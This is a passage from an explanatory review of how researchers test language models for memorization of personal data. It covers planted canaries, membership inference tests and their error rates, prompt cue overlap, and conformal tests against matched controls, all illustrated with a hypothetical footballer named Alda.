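The number of copies needed depends on the model's size and on how common a record is relative to the rest of the training data, so sixteen is not a general threshold. At the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion. Larger models needed fewer copies. After a single copy, even statistical tests that look for much weaker traces did little better than chance on the largest model. Commercial models have far more parameters than Hubble's, which should lower the number of copies needed, but they also train on far more text, which should raise it. Nobody can work out from these experiments how many pages about Alda a 2026 assistant would need.

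Memorization also depends on when the texts appear in training. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models and planted the texts during only part of each run. When they stopped planting after the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized the texts. When they planted all the texts in the last quarter, the model memorized more than a model trained on the same texts throughout the run. In checkpoints from these runs, recovery peaked when the last planted text was added, then declined.

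### Paraphrases and chat logs

Web pages about a real person rarely use identical wording. To imitate this, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini reword every copy of each invented biography differently, and checked automatically that each version still contained all the facts. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model on the reworded biographies.

With nearly the whole original biography in the prompt, the larger model trained on paraphrases chose the missing fact correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on identical copies. But when the prompt contained only a name, the model trained on paraphrases did better at high copy counts. The smaller model, which could not write out the facts, did not show this advantage. Varied wording seems to tie a fact to the person rather than to the sentence around it. Canaries that repeat one text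 exactly may therefore lead researchers to underestimate how much a stranger could learn from a name alone about someone who appears in many differently worded pages.

The researchers used the chat logs to test whether a model could learn something about a person that the training text only implied. The conversations came from an older dataset in which volunteers chatted in the role of an assigned character. In each chat, the researchers renamed one speaker "chatbot" and gave the other a random username, such as FloodBassoon371. They put the chats in the training data but left out the character descriptions. In FloodBassoon371's chat, the user loves dancing but hates country music, and the character description contains much the same information in different words.

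Given a username and ten descriptions, the models chose the right description about as often as chance would. Given a description and ten usernames, they chose the right username at most 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and that result took 64 copies of the chat. The models had memorized the chats themselves, but the better they remembered a chat, the lower the probability they gave the matching description.

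Part of the gap between the two tests may come from the scoring. In the first, the model scores ten different descriptions, and one can score highest just because its words are common. In the second, the model scores the same description after each of ten usernames, so differences in wording can't affect the result. Even so, 34% is weak evidence of inference when the underlying chat was in the training data 64 times. The models had stored text from which a human reader could easily infer the trait, but they could rarely connect the trait to the user.

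### Several experiments in one run

The Hubble project used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics chips. Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the computing needed per experiment by running ten experiments in a single training run. In one of them, they adjusted how often a set of facts about invented but realistic subjects appeared during training. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to these facts, then raised or lowered how often they appeared. By the end, the measure was 0.05, below the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly.

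The researchers tested for interference between experiments before the main run. They took a partly trained model, briefly continued its training with data from one experiment, and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant effects. The same method did detect known connections between standard AI tests. For example, training on the answers to an easy science test raised scores on its harder version by 6.2 percentage points. Wei and colleagues made a similar check by training three models, each with only one broad category of planted text. The results matched those of the model trained on all the planted text.

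However, a canary's exposure can depend on how often other canaries of the same kind appear. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on records that each contained a secret code. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so the maximum exposure is 13.29 bits. In one experiment, they trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to sort questions from bank customers, and some of the training examples included an invented customer name and a code. Median exposure was 3.36 bits when every canary appeared four times, but canaries with four copies reached the maximum when others appeared more often.

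Similarly, Borkar and colleagues found that adding other people's email addresses made a model reveal more of the original ones. If a company reports that its model doesn't memorize anything with fewer than eight copies, that threshold may hold only for the mixture of canaries the company planted.

### The order of training again

Schwarzschild and colleagues also moved canaries with eight copies to different parts of the fine-tuning run. They tried a constant learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and one that declined along a cosine curve. These are the median exposures for the banking task:

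| Learning rate | Canaries in first fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Declining | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

With the constant learning rate, the model remembered later canaries better. With the declining rate, it barely distinguished the late ones from codes it had never seen, presumably because the weights were hardly changing by then. Hubble's learning rate also declined along a cosine curve, to a tenth of its peak, but its models remembered the late texts best. The difference may be that pretraining on 100 billion tokens leaves far more time to forget early records than a short fine-tuning run does. Without knowing the training schedule, we therefore can't infer much from a web page's date about how well a model remembers it.

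### Choosing what to plant

A canary can look like an ordinary record or like text no person would write. Bordt and Pawelczyk confirmed an earlier result that strings with very rare tokens leave a stronger trace than model-written text or random tokens. Such strings are good for estimating the worst case, but they don't resemble Alda's records.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, tried something in between. They had Google's Gemma 3 write emails at high temperatures, which make a model pick improbable words more often. The results read like unusual emails at moderate settings and like gibberish at the highest. They planted 3,000 of these emails among the Enron emails, held back another 3,000, and fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the collection. In separate runs they planted other kinds of canary, including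 template sentences about invented people. One such person is Kim Wells, a 55-year-old clinical embryologist with a made-up address and phone number.

To test recovery, the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and counted how often it completed the next ten. They subtracted the count for held-back canaries to avoid counting endings the model could predict without having seen them. Emails generated at moderately high temperatures leaked more than any other kind of canary, including the template people. A company that had planted only people like Kim Wells would have reported less leakage from the same training procedure. The most random model-written emails were better for detecting whether a canary had been in the training data.

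The best canary also depends on what the company releases. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) planted each canary with 50% probability, fine-tuned a model on movie reviews or news, and had it write artificial reviews or articles. They then searched for traces of the canaries in this text alone. Very odd canaries, which are the easiest to detect in the model itself, left little trace in the text because the model was unlikely to write anything like them. Canaries with an ordinary beginning and a strange ending worked better. A test with only odd canaries could therefore make the artificial text look safe to publish when it isn't.

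### When the answer is visible during training

A fine-tuning example usually has an input and a response that the model should learn to give. Schwarzschild and colleagues put the secret code in every response and varied whether the input showed it too. The model could copy the code if the input showed it, but if the input had the word "redacted" in its place, the model had to associate the code with the customer's name and the rest of the message.

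When the researchers left the code visible during training and hid it only afterward, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances. When they redacted the code during training, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances. Models trained with the code visible always copied a different code if the input contained one, so they had learned to read the code from the context and had hardly stored the originals. Exposure for codes that appeared in the input in disguised form, such as in binary, generally fell between the two. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the portal numbers of their invented job applicants.

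A canary test can overestimate or underestimate memorization. If a tester leaves the code in the prompt, even a model that has memorized nothing will answer perfectly. A tester who plants only codes that are visible in the input, then hides them during the test, will find almost no memorization and may wrongly conclude that the training is safe for records whose details are not in the input. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing every canary with its secret visible, hidden and replaced.

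*Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, by Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), uses a fact about a person instead of a code. The researchers generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 invented patients, each taking a drug with a made-up name, such as "Mabsartinib". They divided the invented patients into groups of 20 and included from 1 to 64 copies of each patient's record, depending on the group. After fine-tuning, they measured how readily the model predicted the drug, first when given the beginning of the patient's record and then when asked which medication starting with "M" the patient took.

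Removing names, addresses and other identifiers before training gave little protection, because the filter left the drug names in place. This shows a weakness in such filters, but it is less clear that the model remembered anything about a patient. A model trained on text containing "Mabsartinib" 64 times may assign it a high probability for anyone, especially when the question supplies the first letter. The study compared each score with that of a model that had not trained on the records and so had never encountered the made-up word. Comparing the score for Mabsartinib with the scores for the other invented patients' drugs would show whether the model had linked it to the right patient.

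The comparison with the untrained model also showed that the groups were not equally difficult. Even before training, the drug names in the 32-copy group were unusually hard to predict. With only 20 patients per group, the draw had not evened out such differences.

### From invented people to real ones

A canary experiment gives about the clearest evidence available on this question, though only for the records it plants. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the model recovers some records only because they are simpler or more famous, and because the details are invented, the model couldn't have learned them elsewhere. A positive result therefore shows that training on those records caused the model to produce the facts, while a negative result shows only that the prompts failed to elicit them, as Hubble's random identifiers demonstrate.

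Applying the result to Alda requires several further assumptions. Unlike an invented person, who has no connections outside the planted text, she has relatives, teammates and a surname that points to Iceland. The experimenters chose the number of copies, but nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model knows how many pages about her were in the training data, how much they differed or when in training they appeared. The models also differ, because outside researchers can plant records only in models they train themselves. Most of the 2026 studies cover only fine-tuning, which is much shorter than pretraining and often repeats the same few thousand examples.

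A developer can avoid this last problem by planting canaries in the training run that produces the final model, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Google's report on its PaLM 2 model included tests for planted records. Such canaries show what the released model does with invented people, though they still don't test Alda's data.

If Alda complains about an assistant that is already on the market, it is too late to plant a canary in its training data, and the records it was trained on were not chosen at random. A tester with the model's weights could fine-tune it on invented biographies, but that would measure how the model learns from new records, not what it had already learned about her. Alda could publish a random number on her website today and check whether a future model ranks it above the numbers she might have drawn instead. This test would require access to the model's token probabilities.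 A high rank would show that the page, or a copy of it, had reached the training data, but not where the model had learned her home town.

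## Testing whether a person's record was in the training data

Alda could use a planted number only to test future models. For a model already released, a tester can take a page that was online before training, such as her player profile, and check whether the model handles its text like text from the training data. Researchers call this membership inference. A text from the training data is a member, and any other text is a non-member. *EL-MIA* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2025) traces the idea to genetics, where researchers asked whether one person's data had gone into a pooled dataset.

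### From loss to likelihood ratios

Most tests start from the model's loss on a text, which is the average negative log probability it assigned to each token. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the simplest test classifies any text with a loss below a chosen threshold as part of the training data. But some text is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it. A profile of Alda full of stock phrases could have a lower loss than an unusual page that was in the training data.

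The zlib test corrects for this by dividing the loss by the text's compressed size, since predictable text compresses well. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, perhaps the bottom 20%. An unseen text is likely to contain a few tokens to which the model gives very low probability, such as the name of Alda's school. Min-K%++ also adjusts for how the model spread its probability over all possible tokens at each position.

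A tester who has a second, similar model can compare the two models' losses on the profile. If both losses are low, the wording is probably easy to predict. If only the tested model's loss is low, that model may have trained on the profile.

The likelihood-ratio test (LiRA) uses many reference models, some trained with the record and some without. Suppose the models trained with Alda's profile have an average loss of 2.0 on it and the others average 2.6, with losses in each group normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the tested model's loss is 2.1, that value is e³, or about 20, times as likely for a model trained with the profile as for one trained without it. A tester would train the same kind of reference models to measure counterfactual memorization, but here they help to classify a model whose training data is unknown.

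### How well the tests work

Hubble allows a fair trial, because chance decided which biographies went into the training data. Wei and colleagues ran four tests on their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, using the held-back biographies as non-members. These are the AUCs for two of the tests:

| Copies of the biography | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
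| Min-K%++ | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.892 | 0.995 | 0.983 |

No test scored above 0.57 on biographies with a single copy, which is close to guessing. With 64 copies, the plain loss test made no mistakes. Few private people have the same paragraph on 64 web pages, so the left columns are closer to Alda's situation.

None of the four tests used reference models, so they may have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, checked this by training more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of up to 100 million passages of web text. The researchers then ran the likelihood-ratio test with 128 reference models. With one pass through the training data, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for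 a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 hardly helped.

Repetition made more difference. The test's AUC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model trained on its data once, and 0.744 for one trained twice on half as much data. A single pass seems to leave too little trace to detect in most cases, even for a tester who can train models with the same design on data from the same pool, which nobody outside the company can do for a commercial assistant.

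Fine-tuned models are much easier to test. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test that found 66.3% of the texts used to fine-tune GPT-2 at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 17.5% for an earlier method. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 for its test, compared with about 0.6 for tests without a reference model. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on patients' letters should take these figures seriously, but they don't apply to one page among trillions of tokens of web text.

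### How dates spoiled the benchmarks

Tests of pretrained models once appeared to work much better. A popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. The dates make the labels reliable, but they make the two groups easy to tell apart. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classifier that only counted words and had no access to any language model. It identified 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, far more than the best membership test on that benchmark.

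A tester would repeat the mistake by comparing Alda's 2019 profile with profiles of players who joined the club in 2026. The model might have a lower loss on the older profile only because its training data covered the league, sponsors and coaches of 2019.

A later benchmark, MIMIR, avoids the date problem by using texts that the developers of the Pile, a public training collection, had set aside at random. Its creators then removed set-aside texts that overlapped too much with the training texts. This was reasonable, since a near-copy of a training text shouldn't count as a non-member, but filtering only one of the two groups made them different again. On some versions of MIMIR, a word-counting classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.86.

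Wang and colleagues instead used a checkpoint from partway through training to compare texts the model had already been trained on with texts it had not. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only by chance, and word-based classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51 at telling them apart. None of six published membership tests did significantly better than that on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers lacked the resources to include the likelihood-ratio test.

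*Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on measurements from inside the model, such as how sharply it focuses on particular earlier words. The paper reports an average AUC of 0.85, including on parts of MIMIR where tests of the model's output score near 0.5. But the classifier learns from labeled members and non-members, so it can also learn any other difference between the two groups. Among the models tested on the Wikipedia texts, it scored highest, at 0.90, on Meta's first LLaMA model. MIMIR's labels record which texts were in the Pile's training portion, and Meta trained LLaMA on a different mix of data, so the labels don't properly apply to it. The high score on LLaMA therefore suggests that the classifier is partly detecting differences between the texts themselves.

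### What a positive result is worth

*Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that accuracy and AUC can reflect biases in the dataset or the model's architecture instead of memorization. Even on a sound benchmark, a tester can't judge from either figure alone how far to trust a single positive result, because that also depends on what share of the tested records were in the training data.

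Suppose a test detects 30% of members and has a false positive rate of 1%. That is generous for a pretrained model, since the tests in *CheckMIABench* detected between 0.6% and 2.5% of members at the same false positive rate. A privacy group runs it on 100,000 personal records, of which one in a thousand was in the training data:

- Of the 100 members, the test flags 30.
- Of the 99,900 non-members, it flags 999.
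- Of the 1,029 records flagged, 30 are members, or about 3%.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.03% for half the positive results to be correct. The starting odds matter just as much. If Alda's profile was on a site that most web crawlers visit, and the tester already gave it an even chance of being in the training data, the same positive result would raise that chance to about 97%. Both calculations assume that the tester knows the false positive rate.

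### Why the false positive rate is unknown

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can know the test's false positive rate for a commercial model. For Alda's profile, that rate is the chance that a model trained on everything except the profile would still trigger the test. Measuring it would mean retraining the model many times without the profile, which is impractical even for someone who has the data and the training procedure.

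Testers therefore estimate the false positive rate as the share of known non-members that trigger the test. Zhang and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how wrong this estimate can be. Suppose half of all models trained without the profile would still have a low loss on it because of random variation in training, while no other unseen text ever has a low loss. The tester would estimate a false positive rate of zero when the real rate for this profile is 50%.

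Finding suitable non-members is also difficult. Texts from after the cutoff have the date problem. A tester can reduce it by comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff, but the published cutoff may be wrong. The developer may also have copied the website a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the supposed members would have been in the training data.

Another proposal is to compare how probable a model finds a published text and its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have published a book about "Leo Osborne". A model trained on none of the novels would still find the published version more probable, because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles about Harry Potter. This is a serious problem for an author who wants to prove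 that a company used the book itself. It is less serious for someone who only wants to know whether a model recalls facts about Alda, since learning them from a newspaper that quoted her profile would also count as recall.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. One is a random canary, like the number Alda could publish on her website. If the test requires the canary to rank among the top k of N equally likely numbers, its false positive rate is at most k/N. This holds only if the canary didn't influence anything else in the training data, so they suggest hiding it in the page's code, where crawlers will collect it but people won't read it.

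Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks as evidence that a model was trained on a text. These are slight biases in word choice set by a secret random key, and a model trained on enough watermarked text picks up the bias. They cite work that detected it when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. A publisher's articles could easily reach that share if someone fine-tuned a model on them, but one person's web pages could never make up that much of a model's training text.

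The remaining option is extraction, which means getting the model to produce a long and unusual passage from the text. The false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. If one of 100 prompts produces Alda's seven-digit phone number, the false positive rate is about 100 in 10 million, or 1 in 100,000, provided all numbers were about equally likely beforehand. This calculation doesn't work for "Reykjavík", which is too easy to guess.

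The argument rules out the guaranteed error rate that a court might want from membership scores. The scores can still be useful as weaker evidence, for example in deciding which documents to examine first. They are also sound in experiments like Hubble, where the researchers control the training data.

### When the developer rewrites the data

A developer may also have reason to make its training data harder to recognize. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) imagine a dispute in which a prosecutor claims that a certain text was in a company's training data, the company may have paraphrased its data before training, and the judge can't see the data.

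To simulate this, they had other language models rewrite articles, forum posts and web pages, keeping the meaning but few of the original phrases. They then fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on either the originals or the paraphrases, and tested it with the originals. When fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights, paraphrasing lowered the average AUC from about 0.68 to 0.58, and to about 0.53 when they also removed names, numbers and dates. The strongest test, which used a reference model, found 12 to 20% of members before paraphrasing, depending on the kind of text, and 3 to 8% after, at a false positive rate of 1%. When they trained all of the model's weights, paraphrasing helped less, and AUCs were still 0.7 to 0.8.

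Ertan and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing left the knowledge in the models but removed the signal the tests rely on. Their evidence that the knowledge remained is thin. On 325 questions graded by other language models, the model scored 47.8 before fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the originals and 52.8 after training on the paraphrases, so there was little added knowledge to keep. Hubble provides better evidence, because its larger model still learned most of the facts from reworded biographies. The problem can arise even when nobody is hiding anything. If a local newspaper retold Alda's profile in its own words and only that version reached the training data, a test of the original profile could easily come out negative even though the model had learned where she grew up.

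### Testing a single detail

A test of a whole page also doesn't show which parts the model has stored. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, score each token separately by comparing its probability in the tested model with its probability in reference models. They fine-tuned models on artificial texts in which every name, address and number was marked as private. A text's overall score poorly predicted the scores of its private tokens. Two of the ten highest-scoring texts contained no private information, and one of those two was a generic business plan in French. In some long texts, averaging hid a high score for a private detail.

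Satvaty and colleagues test whether a particular value filled a particular gap in a training text. For the sentence "____ works at the Enron Corp.", the tester would compare "John Doe" with other names:

score = log(probability of the candidate) − log(average probability of the alternatives)

Researchers trained Pythia models further on sentences containing invented personal details. They made each non-member, a sentence left out of the training data, by replacing one detail with another of the same type. After one pass through the data, standard membership tests had AUCs of about 0.51 to 0.54. Their best method, which compares the candidate detail with five alternatives and scores the words that follow it, reached at most 0.64.

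The formula works better for phone numbers than for home towns. "Reykjavík" would score higher than most other Icelandic towns in almost anybody's profile, so a high score would be little evidence that Alda's record was in the training data. Staufer's method avoids this problem by keeping the fact the same and changing the person, and a careful tester would use both methods.

Membership scores can also help recover details. A model usually writes the most probable token at each step, so one wrong digit can hide a number it has otherwise memorized. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) proposes membership decoding, which favors tokens to which the tested model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. Suppose a training text gives Alice's ID as 123 456 789, but the model completes "123 456" with 666. If 7 was a close second choice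 for the next digit, and the reference model gives 7 no higher probability than any other digit, membership decoding could select it. The model may then produce the remaining 89 by itself.

The method recovered some ten-token endings in which the model's top choice had been wrong once or twice. It needs token probabilities, a reference model that splits text into the same tokens, and the text before the missing part. In the experiments, that preceding text was more than 100 tokens long. Chen and Shokri describe about 90% of training sequences as partially memorized, based on how many tokens the model's top choices get wrong. But a model can also get most of an ordinary sentence right without having seen it, so the recovered digits would be better evidence of recall than the 90% figure.

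### Searching the training data

If the training data is public, a tester can search it for the person's record instead of inferring membership from the model's behavior. This is possible for Pythia, Hubble and OLMo, another family of open models. Wei and colleagues ran such a search to remove web pages that overlapped with Hubble's planted texts, and a manual check found that most of the matches were genuine.

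A search for a person takes more judgment. The tester would look for "Alda Ketilsdóttir", then for spellings without the accent, her email address, and her first name near the name of her club. The tester would have to read each hit, because it may be about a different Alda. The result is a list of documents that someone else can check, which a membership score doesn't provide. From the list, the tester can count the pages that mention her and see whether any of them gives her home town. If the model's data order is published, the tester can also find when in training those pages appeared.

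A search can still miss pages that describe Alda without naming her, like the interview about "our goalkeeper, who is a physiotherapist now". The tester also has to search the final training set, not the raw material. Hubble's web pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but were heavily filtered, so finding Alda's profile in the archive would not show that a model was trained on it.

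Developers of the best-known assistants don't publish their training data, but they could search it themselves. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's own admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model's behavior.

Even a confirmed match doesn't show whether the model remembered an answer or inferred it. As Hubble's biographies showed, a model can memorize one fact from a document and not another. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a test identified a text as training data and how easily they could extract it. Suppose a search of an open model's training data finds Alda's profile, which lists her home town as Reykjavík, and the model gives the same answer. It may have learned the town from the profile, or it may have memorized only her email address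 and guessed the town from her surname.

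## When reproduced details count as memory

Many people build their email address from their name, so a correct address isn't necessarily better evidence of recall than a correct home town, even though there are far more possible addresses than towns. If an assistant correctly gives Alda's address as aldaketils@gmail.com, it may have learned the address from her club's website, or it may have shortened her name and added the most popular email provider. A tester who treats every correct address as memorized will count the answer as recall in either case.

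Testers can exclude answers that the prompt revealed, or check how often the model does equally well on details it can't have memorized.

### Details the prompt gives away

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each detail the prompt already contained:

cue overlap = longest run of characters shared by prompt and detail ÷ length of the detail

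The measure ignores capitalization, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, it leaves out the ending (such as ".com"), scores the parts before and after the @ sign separately, and averages the two scores, weighted by the length of each part.

Suppose the prompt is "The email of Alda Ketilsdóttir is" and the correct answer is aldaketils@gmail.com. All ten letters of "aldaketils" appear in a row in her name, so that part scores 1. The "gmail" part scores 0.8 because four of its five letters, "mail", appear in the prompt's word "email". Weighted by length, the overlap is (10 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) / 15, or 0.93. If Alda's address were markvordur77@gmail.com, after the Icelandic word for goalkeeper, the overlap would be 0.35, and a correct answer would be much harder to explain as a guess.

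Luo and colleagues took names, email addresses and phone numbers from the public training text of three mGPT models, with 560 million to 13 billion parameters, and tested the models in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens that preceded each email address, the largest model reproduced 527 addresses, or 1.08%. The average overlap between the prompt and the address was 0.90 for these addresses and 0.50 for the ones it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers came after a fax number or an extension that differed by only a digit or two. For prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language.

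Other prompts gave only the person's name, or the name and one other detail. With these, the largest model produced 172 correct email addresses, 143 of them from Gmail. Across the three models, about 80% of the correct addresses were from Gmail. The few correct phone numbers all came from Russian examples where the email address in the prompt already contained the digits.

The strongest evidence comes from 16,826 examples whose email addresses were not in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the model produced these addresses about as often as addresses it had been trained on. Huang and colleagues, however, found that a model tested on the Enron emails did much better on addresses from its training data than on others. Two differences would make recall easier to see in their study. They removed the easily guessed company addresses, and an address in an email archive probably recurs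 in many message headers, whereas many email addresses on the web appear only once or twice.

### What the overlap measure gets wrong

An overlap filter can discard details that the model has memorized. If a hundred web pages gave Alda's address as aldaketils@gmail.com, a model might well have stored it, but the filter would exclude it because its overlap is 0.93. Luo and colleagues require success at low overlap before a claim of memorization can be valid. That rule is sensible for avoiding false claims, but the near-zero rates it produces don't estimate how much the models have stored.

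The filter also lets through some guesses based on general knowledge. "Reykjavík" shares hardly any letters with "Alda Ketilsdóttir", so it would pass as a low-overlap answer even though her surname makes it the obvious guess. Because the measure detects only copied characters, it is more useful for email addresses and phone numbers than for most facts about a person's life.

A few of the correct answers are hard to explain by overlap. The largest model completed one Belarusian email address that had no characters in common with its prompt. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Enron emails, it produced 333 addresses. Overlap was 0.77 for correct answers and 0.55 for wrong ones, a narrower gap than in the first test.

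The models are also much smaller and older than the assistants people use in 2026, and the researchers looked only at their outputs and didn't try attacks that use the weights. Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model readily reproduced planted email addresses that appeared often enough in its training data. The mGPT results are good evidence that earlier studies counted many guesses as leaks, but they don't show that current models rarely memorize personal details.

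### Comparing with people the model has not seen

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) run the same procedure on text from outside the training data and compare the results, instead of trying to list every way a prompt might help. In a deliberately silly example, they asked a chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data word for word. It repeated 70.1% of them, but it also repeated 70.6% of passages from outside that data, so the high success rate isn't evidence of memorization.

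They found the same problem in a published method that searches for strange prompts and counts a sentence as memorized if a prompt shorter than the sentence makes the model produce it. With a slightly relaxed criterion for success, the method worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the tested model's training had ended.

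Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a conformal test, a statistical method based on ranks:

1. The tester fixes the model, the prompt, the way of scoring answers and the highest acceptable false positive rate.
2. The tester collects N matched controls. They should resemble the candidate in everything that affects the score, but the model must not have trained on them or on near-copies of them.
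3. The tester scores the candidate and every control in exactly the same way.
4. The tester calculates a p-value from the candidate's rank.
5. If the p-value is no higher than the chosen rate, the tester concludes that the model has memorized the candidate. Otherwise the tester makes no claim.

The formula for the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

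If the model had not seen the candidate either, the candidate's score would be one more draw from the same pool, equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks. Its chance of ranking in the top 5% would then be at most 5%. The tester doesn't need to know how the scores are distributed. If the candidate ties with another score, it is ranked below that score.

Suppose a model gives Alda's real phone number a probability of 0.002 after the words "Alda Ketilsdóttir's phone number is". The tester finds 99 other Icelandic women who have never published their numbers and measures the probability of each woman's real number after her own name. One control scores 0.002 or more, perhaps because her number is easy to guess, such as 888 8888. Then p = (1 + 1) / 100 = 0.02, which is low enough for a tester who accepts a 5% false positive rate but not for one who insists on 1%. If no control had scored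 that high, p would have been 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 controls. A tester who wants a false positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 controls.

The same test would probably not detect memory of her home town. The model gives "Reykjavík" a probability of 0.40 for Alda, but about a third of the controls are also from Reykjavík, and the model can guess this from their names. If 15 controls score 0.40 or higher, p is 0.16 and the tester makes no claim. The model may still have memorized her home town, since a stored fact and a good guess can lead to the same probability.

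The error rate applies to each test separately. Someone who checks ten facts about Alda at the 1% level has up to a 10% chance of making at least one false claim. Keeping that chance to 5% or less means testing each fact at the 0.5% level, which takes at least 199 controls. For a list of memorized details about many people, a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, can instead limit the expected share of false claims on the list, under some further assumptions.

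The test doesn't fully answer the objection that Zhang, Das and colleagues raised against membership inference. The test's false positive rate is an average over people like the controls, and Alda's own details could be unusually easy for a model to produce without her data. Cooper and colleagues accept that every claim is relative to the chosen controls. If the controls' details are harder to guess than hers, the threshold will be too low. If some of the controls were in the training data, the threshold will tend to be too high, and the test will miss details the model has memorized.

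### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tested how much the length of a passage matters, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 had trained on and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. They gave the 32-billion-parameter model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the text exactly.

The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages, against a false positive rate of 1.84% calculated from the unseen ones. About a quarter of the apparent memorization could therefore be explained without memorization. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single control, which contained older text that had probably been in the training data.

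An exact-match test gives only a yes or no, so the researchers also scored passages by the probability the model gave to the true continuation. At a false positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized. A 50-token continuation needed only about 0.000009, because the model almost never gave an unseen continuation of that length a probability that high. The model reproduced longer continuations less often, but they were stronger evidence of memorization. After subtracting the false positive rate, the test identified 1.06% of the training passages as memorized at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50.

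These controls have a milder form of WikiMIA's date problem, which may inflate the results, because the training passages came from entries dated 2021 to 2023. Old text in some of the new articles had the opposite effect. A manual search found 12 controls with text from before the cutoff, and removing them raised the share of passages identified as memorized at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. Since 12 bad controls in 5,000 made that much difference, anyone using 99 people as controls needs to check each one carefully.

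### Memorized but out of reach

A detail can pass the test even if the model would almost never write it. If each attempt produces the detail with probability p, a user needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. For Alda's phone number, where p is 0.002, that is about 1,500 attempts. A stranger would then have to pick out the right number from 1,500 answers, which would be easy only if the model produced hers more often than any other.

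The gap can be large for books. Cooper and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, and used a Dan Brown novel published in 2025 as a control. After removing quotations from older works, they set a threshold at the highest probability the model gave to any 50-token passage in the newer book, rounded up to 10⁻²¹. Passages above this threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Because the threshold comes from one control book, it has no certified false positive rate, but the same method found almost no memorization in Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, one of the four books tested.

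A passage at the threshold would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the book could be produced within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with controls and a user could get it with a realistic number of attempts. That number depends on the method. A systematic search that used about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts recovered some passages that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000.

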